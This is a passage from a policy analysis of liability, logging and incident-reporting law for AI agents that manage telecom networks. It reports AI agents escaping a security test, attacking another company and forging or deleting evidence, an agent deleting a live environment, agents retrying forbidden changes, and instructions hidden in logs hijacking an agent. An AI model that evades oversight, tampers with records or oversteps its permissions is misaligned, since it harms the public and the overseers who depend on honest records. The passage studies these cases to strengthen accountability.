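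The claimant also gets help with evidence. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. A court can also presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. This rule is less useful for a network agent outside the AI Act's high-risk category, because the Act's logging duty wouldn't apply.

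If a court finds the agent defective, the integrator can't reduce what it owes the injured person by pointing out that the operator granted excessive permissions, although it may try to recover part of the money from others afterwards. Any liability cap in the integrator's contracts doesn't bind the injured person either. The model provider, however, doesn't have to pay if it proves that the defect came from the integrator's design, such as connecting a general-purpose model to live routing without a verifier.

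No court has yet applied the directive to a chain of events this long, from a misread alarm to a failed call to a death. The link between the failed call and the death may be the hardest to prove, because a doctor would have to say whether an earlier ambulance would have saved the patient.

### The liability directive that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. It would have reduced the evidence a claimant needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed a causal link under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*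 (2025) recounts. It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

The withdrawal matters most for losses that product liability doesn't cover. Even if the directive had passed, the shop that couldn't take card payments could have recovered its losses only in a country whose law compensates pure economic loss. There, the directive could have helped it get a court to order disclosure of the agent's records, but only if the agent was high-risk. For most network agents, the shop would have had to rely on national disclosure rules to obtain information divided among the operator, the integrator and the model provider.

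### What a usable record contains

Whoever has to answer to a regulator or a court needs to know what the agent did and why. The evidence trace of Bilal and colleagues, an ordered list of tool calls and outputs, covers part of this. A complete record of the hypothetical outage would contain:

- the identity of the agent that acted, and the alarm or person that started its work
- its permissions at that moment, such as write access to all regional routers
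- the evidence it read, in the form it received, with the time of each reading
- the exact routing change it sent and the router's response
- the approver, which in this case means the manager who had authorised changes of this kind in advance
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools

The record of an agent's permissions needs a timestamp because an operator may narrow them within minutes of an outage. The exact input matters because a summary could hide the fact that the agent misread an alarm. If the alarm was clear and the agent misunderstood it, the integrator has something to correct, but if the alarm was wrong, the operator's monitoring is at fault. Nobody can replay the case on the same model without knowing the model version, and even then one replay may not reproduce the mistake, because agents are inconsistent.

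A shared login destroys much of this record. Suppose two engineers and an agent all use an account called "netops-admin". If the log shows that netops-admin raised a routing cost at 2:14, any of the three could have done it. The log also can't show whether an engineer approved the change, because the agent's request and the engineer's approval would both appear under the same name.

An inherited login causes similar trouble even if only one engineer uses it. The agent's actions appear in the log under the name of an engineer who may have been asleep, with all of that engineer's permissions, whether or not the agent needed them. The operator also can't block the agent without locking out the engineer, possibly in the middle of an emergency. Separate identities are easy to set up beforehand, but nobody can reliably add them to a log afterwards.

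*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a record before an agent can act. Each task starts with a data object that names the organisation, the user, the user's role, the tools allowed and an expiry time. The agent can't broaden the object's scope while the task is running, and the system refuses any tool call that doesn't include the object. It also logs refusals, so an investigator could see that an agent had tried a forbidden change four times before it found one that was allowed.

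The design is for security teams at financial firms, and Fatouros and colleagues don't claim to have validated it in production. A telecom operator could use the same principle, but it would have to decide what happens if the record-keeping service fails during an outage. Blocking every change would keep the record complete but could seriously harm customers. Giving human engineers a separate emergency identity seems better than letting the agent continue unrecorded.

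### Tamper-evident logs

A good record is of little use if someone can alter it afterwards. The operator usually holds the log, and after an outage it has a reason to make the log look better. The agent may also be able to change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence.

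Brömme's proposal uses a hash function $H$, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. In a simple version, each event $e_i$ in the log receives a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the two pieces of data together. Altering an old event changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. The operator regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a service outside its control, and anyone with that copy can later detect the alteration. The sensitive contents of the log stay with the operator.

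Brömme uses a blockchain for the outside copy but accepts that a trusted timestamping service could do the same job. It matters that someone other than the operator keeps the copy, because an append-only log on the operator's own servers still requires everyone to trust the operator.

A fingerprint can show that a record hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. If the agent misreads an alarm and logs its mistaken interpretation, the fingerprint won't reveal the error. A compromised system could also record a harmless command in place of the one it sent, or omit an event. Brömme recommends signed records, separate duties and independent monitoring to reduce these risks, but presents no test of the design.

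An operator can catch some omissions by comparing the agent's log with the routers' logs. If the routers received 41 changes from the agent and its log contains only 40, one is missing. This works only if the agent has its own login, because otherwise the operator can't tell its changes from anyone else's.

### Should responsibility stop with the operator?

One side of the dispute holds that the operator's existing responsibility is enough. The operator chooses the agent, grants its permissions and knows the network, so it is in the best position to prevent an outage. A regulator also has a single company to contact in an emergency. If responsibility were divided, the operator, the integrator and the model provider could spend months blaming one another. The provider of a general-purpose model also can't know which router carries a city's emergency calls.

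Some politicians in Brussels take a similar view of AI in general. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, repeatedly said in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, also considers the Act a complete set of rules and opposes more regulation. But the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, so even a perfect version of it would address only compliance.

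Critics argue that operators can't inspect or control the model their agent depends on. This is true of operators that rent a model through the cloud, who can test what it does but can't see why it does it or stop the provider from replacing it. Lovejoy (2026) of Kyndryl writes that existing security policies generally assume human decision-makers and predictable software, and lists "weak accountability models" among the gaps.

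Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the liability directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal after lawmakers called for the proposal to be revived. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

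The hypothetical outage partly supports each side. The agent might have misread the alarm because the integrator had swapped two alarm codes in a tool's description, or because the model provider had replaced the model overnight and the new one interpreted the same alarm differently. In either case, a cap of 10,000 customers would have prevented most of the harm, and only the operator could have set it. Holding the operator responsible is therefore a good way to limit the size of an outage.

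Holding the operator responsible is less effective at preventing the next incident. The operator can take away the agent's write access, but it can't correct the model and may never learn that the model had changed. Other operators may have the same faulty tool description without knowing it. This is a good reason to require integrators and model providers to announce changes, keep old versions available for a time, preserve their part of the record and cooperate with investigators. Article 25 of the AI Act already requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Extending that duty to every agent with write access to shared infrastructure would be a modest step and wouldn't weaken the operator's responsibility.

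Making suppliers pay more in every case is harder to justify. If a model provider were liable for all economic losses from an outage at any operator, it might refuse to serve telecom companies or charge them far more. But if its liability is capped at a small fee, it has little financial reason to test its updates on network tasks. A higher minimum cap for agents that can affect many customers would be a reasonable compromise, although nobody seems to have worked out what it should be.

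### What "user error" leaves out

Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error" because the engineer's role was misconfigured. Giving a regulator that explanation would concede much of the fault, because the company that runs a service is responsible for its access controls. An overly broad role is the company's failure whether an engineer or an agent used it.

Labelling a failure as the user's fault has more effect on who pays. Amazon developed Kiro and also ran the service that failed, so blaming the user only moved the fault from its product to its staff. If a telecom operator had bought the agent from another company, blaming the user would have moved the cost from the seller to the buyer. It would be a weaker defence against an injured member of the public under the new product liability rules, because manufacturers have to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and giving an agent an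 engineer's existing login is highly foreseeable.

The label also leaves out Kiro's choice to delete a live environment. Amazon reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error. That review may well have explained the choice, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published it.

In the hypothetical outage, it isn't clear who the user would be. Nobody approved the routing change, and the engineer on duty may have learned of it from the alarms. The closest candidate is the manager who granted the agent write access months earlier, under limits that Article 20 required the board to approve.

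## Reporting incidents that an agent causes or repairs

An operator can keep a complete record of an agent's mistake without ever having to disclose it outside the company. Whether the operator must report the mistake to a regulator depends on thresholds, most of which concern how long an outage lasted, how many people it affected or whether an attacker caused it. In the hypothetical outage, a difference of 20 minutes determines whether the operator must file a report in the United States.

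### The main reporting rules

In the table, a user-minute means one user without service for one minute. CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, whose detailed rule is not yet in force.

| Rule | Trigger | Threshold | Deadlines | Recipient | Must the report give the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Event that compromises data or services | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month for the final report | National authority or incident-response team | Yes, the likely threat or root cause, in the final report |
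| Regulation 2024/2690, for cloud services | Same | Any of several, including complete loss for over 30 minutes, or limited service for over an hour for more than 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller | Same | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Malfunction of a high-risk system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Market-surveillance authority | Yes, a link to the AI system must be at least reasonably likely |
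| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Exploited flaw or severe security incident in a product | Severity, for incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National incident-response team and ENISA | Yes, in the final report on an incident |
| US outage rule | Significant loss of phone service | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, or another test that also starts at 30 minutes | 120 minutes, 72 hours, 30 days for most providers | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Not by name, but the final report needs all pertinent information |
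| CIRCIA (pending) | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | The final rule will define it | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | CISA | The final rule will settle the details |
| India's telecom cybersecurity rules of 2024 | Security incident in a telecom network | No numerical minimum | 6 hours, with more details within 24 | Central government | No |

The three EU laws place the reporting duty on different companies. NIS2 binds the operator, the AI Act binds the provider of the AI system (normally the integrator), and the Cyber Resilience Act binds the manufacturer of a product. The manufacturer's duty is the newest and has applied since 11 September 2026, as Brömme notes.

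Regulation 2024/2690 doesn't cover public phone networks, so each member state decides when a phone outage is severe enough to report under NIS2. The same outage could be reportable in one country but not in another.

Even where the thresholds are exact, they can fail to match the harm an outage does. Suppose the 13-hour Kiro outage, which stopped a tool for tracking cloud spending, had happened in the EU. If the tool counts as a cloud service in its own right and more than 5% of its EU users lost access, Amazon would have had to report the outage. A 25-minute failure of an entire cloud service could do far more damage but would meet neither of the time thresholds in the table.

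Of the deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a cyber incident, India's is the shortest, at six hours. Within 24 hours, the company must also report the number of users affected, the duration, the area, the effect on the service and the remedy. A company can count its customers that quickly but often can't find out why an agent misread an alarm, so it makes sense that the cause isn't on the list. Without a later report, though, the government may never learn the cause.

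### The hypothetical outage under the US rule

The FCC's rule, in the version in eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications* (2026), covers outages whatever their cause. For a phone network with $N$ users potentially affected for $t$ minutes, the general test is

$$t \ge 30 \quad \text{and} \quad N\,t \ge 900{,}000$$

The FCC already applied both conditions in 2004, when it set out general criteria for all types of network in the Federal Register (2004).

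The agent in the hypothetical case cuts off 300,000 customers. In version A, service returns after 25 minutes:

$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7.5 \text{ million user-minutes}$$

This is more than eight times the required number, but the outage is five minutes too short, so the operator doesn't have to report it. In version B, service returns after 45 minutes:

$$300{,}000 \times 45 = 13.5 \text{ million user-minutes}$$

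Version B meets both conditions, so the operator has to report it.

An outage that affects 300,000 customers reaches 900,000 user-minutes after three minutes, so whether it must be reported then depends only on whether it lasts 30 minutes. An operator would have to report an outage that affected 30,000 people for 30 minutes, but not one that affected a million people for 29 minutes.

Failed emergency calls don't change the result, because the rule's separate tests for outages that affect 911 centres also require the outage to last at least 30 minutes. About seven emergency calls would be expected to fail in version A, and the FCC would not necessarily hear of any of them.

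In version B the operator would probably also have to warn the affected 911 centres within 30 minutes of discovering the reportable outage. If it discovered at minute 30 that the outage had reached the threshold, it would have until minute 60, which is 15 minutes after service had returned. The warning must include the cause as best the operator knows it. The operator would have 120 minutes from discovery to notify the FCC, 72 hours to submit an initial report and 30 days to submit a final one. Someone authorised to bind the company must attest under oath that the final report is true.

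An agent could draft all three, since it has the logs, but it would be describing its own mistake. The person who signs should therefore compare the draft with the routers' records. The rule also has no specific item for automation, so "a routing change caused an unexpected loss of service" could describe a change made by an engineer, a script or an agent.

Other operators may learn nothing from even a detailed outage report to the FCC, because these reports are presumed confidential. State and federal agencies with direct access to them may publish only anonymous totals that combine at least four providers. These limits protect trade secrets and keep attackers from studying weak points, but they also mean that an operator could repeat a mistake that another operator using the same agent has already reported.

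### How fast repair hides mistakes

A reporting threshold based on duration worked reasonably well when repair depended on people, because an outage that ended in ten minutes was usually minor. Automatic rollback makes duration a weaker guide to severity, since a bad change can now affect a whole country and be reversed before the outage has lasted long enough to require a report.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which most repairs are short and a few take very long. If the average repair takes $m$ minutes, the share of outages that last at least 30 minutes is

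$$e^{-30/m}$$

The table applies this to an operator whose outages are all large enough to meet the user-minute condition.

| Average repair time | Outages a year | Expected reports to the FCC | Total outage time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 | 6.1 | 600 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 2.2 | 200 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 0.5 | 100 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5.0 | 1,000 minutes |

Customers gain from faster repair as long as the number of outages stays the same. But the operator in the last row has ten times as many outages as the operator in the first row, and more total outage time. Because it files fewer reports, a regulator who counted reports would wrongly conclude that the network had become more reliable.

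Real repair times won't follow this curve exactly, and nobody outside the operators knows how many short outages agents cause. The model shows only that a fall in reports isn't enough to determine whether agents make a network safer.

The NIS2 directive sets no minimum duration, and it covers incidents that were capable of causing severe disruption even if they didn't. Version A could therefore be reportable in the EU, depending on national law. Under Regulation 2024/2690, an incident is also significant if it could cause a death or considerable damage to someone's health. A telecom regulator that adopted this criterion would have a strong case for requiring a report on both versions, because even a brief outage can cause a death if it blocks emergency calls.

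#### Repeated small failures

Regulation 2024/2690 also has a rule on recurring incidents. A company must treat several minor incidents as one significant incident if they meet three conditions:

- They happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

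The financial condition makes the rule weak against short outages. Refunds in version A come to about €5,100, so a large operator would need about 98 such outages to reach €500,000 through refunds alone. Compensation to business customers and other direct costs would lower that number, but the operator could still cut off 300,000 people many times before it had to file a report.

The condition on root cause is also hard to apply to agents. Suppose an agent misreads an alarm in March and trusts an outdated inventory in May. An investigator might say that these errors have two different causes, or that both happened because the agent acts without checking its evidence. The company decides first, and it has a reason to prefer two causes. The regulation requires companies to look for recurring incidents every quarter, but if an agent repairs each fault and closes the ticket, nobody may have established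 the causes that the company needs to compare.

The rule would cover more agent errors if a company also had to add up the user-minutes from separate outages. Ten outages like version A within six months would total 75 million user-minutes, and the third would take the total past a threshold of, say, 20 million.

#### Repairing a symptom

An agent can also hide an incident that it did not cause. *Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure* points out that an agent may restart a crashing service or add capacity to absorb a surge in traffic, and so prevent anyone from noticing the attack that caused the problem.

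Suppose an intruder's program crashes a server six times a day, and an agent restarts the server within 40 seconds each time. The service is down for at most four minutes a day, which few customers would notice. An engineer who had to restart the server by hand would probably ask why it kept crashing by the second day, but the agent may only record six successful repairs a day.

The article calls such a repair a compliance failure if the underlying attack meets the NIS2 reporting threshold and the agent doesn't escalate it. But the operator may not breach the reporting duty, because the 24-hour deadline starts when the operator becomes aware of a significant incident. An operator that let its agent close alarms without anyone seeing them would be more exposed under Article 21, which requires a working process for handling incidents.

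Under NIS2, it is also unclear when an operator becomes aware of an incident that only its agent has detected. If the agent identifies an outage at 2:14 and an engineer reads the log at 9:00, the operator could argue that it has almost seven extra hours to report. Counting from 2:14 is more sensible, since the operator could otherwise delay its deadline by reading its logs late.

Operators can avoid most of the problem with two rules enforced outside the language model. The agent must alert a person whenever one of its changes causes a loss of service, even if it has already reversed the change. After a set number of repairs to the same component, such as three in a day, it must hand the case to a person instead of closing it.

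### An authorised agent's mistake

Under NIS2, an incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The FCC's definition of an outage covers a significant loss of communications due to any failure of the provider's network. Neither definition requires that someone attacked the network or exceeded a permission, so an agent's mistake can meet both.

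US cybersecurity law is narrower. CIRCIA builds on a definition of an incident as something that jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". In the hypothetical case, the routing change was a mistake, but the operator had given its agent permission to change routing, so the outage may not count as a cyber incident.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) suggests that courts may be reluctant to treat misused permission as a lack of permission. The Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer-crime statute. The decision doesn't control CIRCIA, but it rejected a reading similar to the argument that the operator authorised the agent to repair the network and not to disconnect 300,000 people. That argument would make authority depend on the purpose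 of an action rather than on access.

The Kiro outage is a harder case because Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The argument that an agent acted with lawful authority is weaker if nobody meant to grant the permissions it used. But somebody at Amazon configured the role, and the agent did not have to break in.

If an attacker hides an instruction in a log and the agent follows it, the attacker had no authority, even though the agent used valid credentials. The same routing command could therefore be a reportable cyber incident or an internal mistake, depending on what the agent had read beforehand. An operator might need weeks to find out which, but CIRCIA would require a report within 72 hours of when the operator reasonably believed an incident had occurred.

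CISA's current reporting form also focuses on attackers. It covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' methods to describe what happened (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A misread alarm fits none of these categories well. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so an operator would be using the form voluntarily.

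The narrow US definition matters less for phone networks because the FCC's outage rule covers much of what it leaves out. It matters more for cloud services and data centres, which the rule covers only if they provide or maintain communications networks or services. The rule also excludes vendors that only sell equipment, but an integrator that helps run an operator's network under contract may have to report outages itself.

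The Cyber Resilience Act also covers attacks more clearly than mistakes. If attackers had exploited a weakness in the agent to insert instructions, the integrator would probably have to report it. If the agent had misread an alarm, the integrator could argue that the product's security was intact. The Act may not apply at all if the integrator supplies the agent only as an online service.

### What the AI Act adds

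An integrator has no duty to report an incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act unless its agent is high-risk, no matter how many people the incident affects. Few network agents would be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The operator may still report an outage under NIS2, but the integrator's other customers may not hear about it.

Even if the agent were classed as high-risk, the incident might go unreported. A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is serious and irreversible, and the operator reversed the routing change in both versions of the hypothetical. A death would be reportable even if the agent caused it indirectly, through a failed call to an ambulance. The provider would have ten days to report it, but only if it learned of the death and found a causal link to the agent reasonably likely, and a hospital has no reason to tell an integrator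 that a patient's call did not connect.

Under the AI Act, an operator that deploys an AI system must immediately inform the provider and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident. If the operator is also the provider and already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Whether NIS2's duties are equivalent depends on which requirements are compared, because an operator reporting under NIS2 must identify the likely root cause but not whether an AI system was involved.

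Article 73 will probably have little effect on network agents before December 2027, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure until then.

#### Several agents, no single culprit

The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for Article 73 in autumn 2025. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft focuses on one AI system failing on one occasion. One of its examples of a different kind of failure is the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes.

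A network could fail in a similar way. Suppose one agent moves traffic from a crowded link to a quiet one. A second agent, from another integrator, sees the quiet link filling up and moves the traffic back. If both react within a minute, they could switch the traffic back and forth until calls begin to fail. Each agent made a reasonable change, given the information it had. Each integrator could check its own logs, find no malfunction and decide it had nothing to report.

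The criticism is fair, although the Act is broader than the draft guidelines as Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe them. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm to which an AI system indirectly leads, and does not require a single system to be the only cause. The Commission also classifies agents that act together for a combined purpose as one system, so it would be strange to separate them after an accident. But agents from competing companies that merely share a network have no combined purpose and would remain separate systems. The final guidelines should explain who reports when such agents interfere with each other.

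Article 73 is legally binding, but the guidelines, like those on classification, are not, so a court could adopt the broader interpretation even if the guidelines didn't change. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe the guidelines, mistakenly, as legally binding from August 2026.

#### What model providers report

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty applies if the EU classifies a model as posing systemic risk. The code of practice for these companies sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm.

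This duty doesn't depend on whether the agent is high-risk, so it could apply where Article 73 doesn't. But a model provider may not know that its model was involved in an outage. The provider may receive thousands of requests a minute through a cloud service, and it can't tell which one led to a routing change. The code suggests that providers watch news reports and make it easier for customers to tell them about incidents. Neither measure would be likely to reveal the model's role in a 25-minute outage that the operator publicly described as a "configuration error".

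A company that offers a model through its own cloud service may also have to report failures of that service under NIS2. Such a report would cover outages of the model, but not errors the model makes while it is running.

### Proposals for better reports

Regulators could identify agents' mistakes by adding one field to most reporting systems. The FCC already has staff who could use the answers, since they analyse outage reports for trends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). NIS2 requires each member state to send ENISA an anonymous summary of incidents every three months, and a common field would let ENISA compare countries.

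A box marked "AI involved" would count coincidences too, so a more useful form would ask:

- Did an agent make the change that started the outage?
- Did an agent try to repair it, and did the attempt help?
- Did a person approve the change beforehand?
- Which versions of the agent and its model were running?

Operators should also report each year how many changes their agents and their engineers made, so that a regulator can calculate incident rates as well as totals. The public now depends on what companies choose to disclose, as when Microsoft volunteered that AI agents had not caused its November outage.

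Near-miss reports would also cover failures that did not reach customers. NIS2 already allows companies to report near misses voluntarily, whereas CIRCIA leaves out events that threatened a system but did not harm it. Aviation has a longer tradition of such reports. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report dangerous situations confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and they receive some protection from penalties in return. Operators might be more open about agents if a regulator promised not to base fines on near-miss reports.

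Reporting every blocked change would produce too much paper. Take the operator whose agent makes 200 changes a day, of which 1% are harmful, with a verifier that stops 95% of those:

$$200 \times 0.01 \times 0.95 \times 365 \approx 694$$

near misses a year. A regulator could ask for the total and a full account of only those that would have cut off more than, say, 10,000 customers. It could treat a short outage like version A in the same way. The FCC could also add a test with no minimum duration. A threshold of five million user-minutes, for example, would catch version A without adding reports on small, brief faults.

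Fernández Ashman and colleagues want users, researchers, whistleblowers and other outsiders to be able to report incidents too, and found no structured way for them to do so in the draft guidelines. The Kiro outage supports their proposal, because the public learned of the agent's role from employees. Customers would be less useful sources than staff at the operator and the integrator, because customers can tell that a call failed but not whether an agent caused the failure. Staff reports would need checking, but a regulator can ask for the logs, which a newspaper usually can't do.

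In the EU, one incident can require separate reports under several laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where companies could meet their reporting duties under NIS2 and several other laws, including those on data protection and financial resilience. The proposal is separate from the AI law adopted in July 2026, though both are part of the same simplification package. The entry point would reduce duplicate work, but version A still wouldn't be reportable, because each law would keep its own thresholds. The entry point also wouldn't reveal that an agent was involved, but its shared form would be a convenient place for the questions about agents.

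### The case against more reporting

The strongest practical objection is that reports take time from the people repairing the network. The Congressional Research Service says that ACA Connects, which represents small and medium-sized broadband companies, told the FCC that small operators lack the staff to file status reports during a disaster. Public-safety groups answered that small operators' reports give the FCC a more detailed picture. The FCC sided with the public-safety groups in 2024, partly because small operators often serve rural areas it would otherwise know little about.

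CIRCIA has met broader opposition. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), commenters objected that the rule covered too many companies, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, did little to align with other rules and would collect sensitive information from victims. Overlap is a real burden, because a single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of the debate.

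These objections justify caution about urgent reports, which take staff time away from repairs, but they are weaker against a yearly count of agents' changes, failures and automatic rollbacks. An operator that runs agents responsibly already logs each change, so software could produce most of the count. An operator that couldn't produce it would lack adequate records of what its agents do, which is a more serious problem than the work of reporting.

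If CISA received hundreds of reports of harmless restarts, its staff could overlook one that concealed an attack. This is a reason to collect only totals for minor events and to reserve full reports for failures that were large, repeated or hard to explain.

### Recent moves to reduce reporting in the United States

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its reporting duties still aren't in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026. In February it announced meetings to gather input on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal (Mayer Brown, 2026). It held town halls in June that offered possible clues to the final version (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

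Officials had already indicated they would adjust the process after industry's reaction, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, Mascellino reported. CISA doesn't appear to have published it by 5 December.

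A narrower rule might not change much for agents' mistakes, because CISA can't remove the phrase "without lawful authority," which comes from the statute. CISA could explain how the phrase applies to software that misuses valid permissions. But it would be hard to write an explanation that includes the Kiro case but excludes ordinary bugs, and Congress may be better placed to fix the definition.

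The FCC has also reduced reporting requirements, though only in its disaster reporting system. Under *Resilient Networks* (2026), an order the FCC adopted in May, companies that file by hand will complete one form instead of up to ten worksheets and can confirm with one click that nothing has changed since the previous day. The order also drops the final report and exempts companies that have no network facilities of their own. The FCC argued that staff should spend the time restoring service. The final report mainly described equipment that was still out of order, so dropping it probably loses little information about causes.

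While disaster reporting is active in an area, the FCC suspends ordinary outage reports for companies that file their disaster reports on time. This older rule matters more for agents because the disaster forms cover which equipment is working and how many customers lack service, but the order doesn't mention any question about whether a storm or a faulty change caused the loss.

Operators also rely heavily on automation during storms, as T-Mobile did during Winter Storm Fern. If an agent cut off a city during a hurricane, the disaster reports might not distinguish that outage from the ones the storm caused. The FCC could close this gap by requiring a short report after the disaster on any large outage that began with a change to the network rather than physical damage or a power cut.

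## Supply-chain rules and dependence on a few vendors

Competing operators often buy from the same suppliers, so a fault at one supplier can affect several networks at once. This was already true of routers and radio equipment. A network agent adds layers to the supply chain, and the operator may have no contract with the companies that supply some of them.

| Layer | What it does | Concentration |
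|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets alarms and plans the work | Three US companies took about 88% of business spending on model access in 2025 |
| Cloud host | Runs the model and often the agent | Three US companies had about 62% of the world market in late 2025 |
| Agent software | Combines the model with instructions, permissions and checks | Many sellers, but they build on a few models |
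| Tool connectors | Let the agent query and change other systems | Many products, but few shared standards |
| Network equipment | Carries out the commands | Five companies supply nearly all radio equipment, or three where governments exclude Huawei and ZTE |

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated the model shares at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its ranking. Synergy Research Group put the cloud shares at 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. Both estimates cover businesses in general. Telecom may be more concentrated, because equipment makers choose a model and a cloud for their customers. Nokia and Ericsson, for example, have chosen Amazon's cloud for some of their automation products.

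If $s_i$ is the market share of provider $i$, the chance that two randomly chosen customers use the same one of these three model providers is

$$\sum_i s_i^2 = 0.40^2 + 0.27^2 + 0.21^2 \approx 0.28$$

If ten operators chose providers in line with average market shares, about four would depend on the largest provider. An operator may also be unable to see its dependence from its contracts. It might buy agents from two integrators as a precaution, then find out during an outage that both use the same model in the same data centre.

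Tool connectors get less attention than models. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Attack* that a compromised plug-in or a manipulated response from an interface can change an agent's behaviour without anyone breaking into the operator's own systems.

### Losing a model overnight

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

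Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days later. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

No telecom operator appears to have reported an outage as a result. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer that had tested its agent on one of them could have switched. But customers could not have predicted this interruption from a supplier's record of technical reliability, because nothing had broken. A stronger service guarantee wouldn't have helped either, since Anthropic had to obey the order regardless of its contracts.

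Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Nearly all of a European operator's staff would fail such a check, so the operator would have lost access even if Anthropic could have kept serving Americans.

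A model can also become unavailable while an agent is halfway through a change. If the agent has updated six of ten routers, the network may be in a state that nobody planned. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper on banks and other financial firms, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. For a network agent, software outside the model should be able to finish or reverse the change without instructions from the model.

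### Updates and shared mistakes

A faulty update leaves the service running but makes it worse, possibly for every customer on the same day. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had set their software to stay a version behind as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover this type of file.

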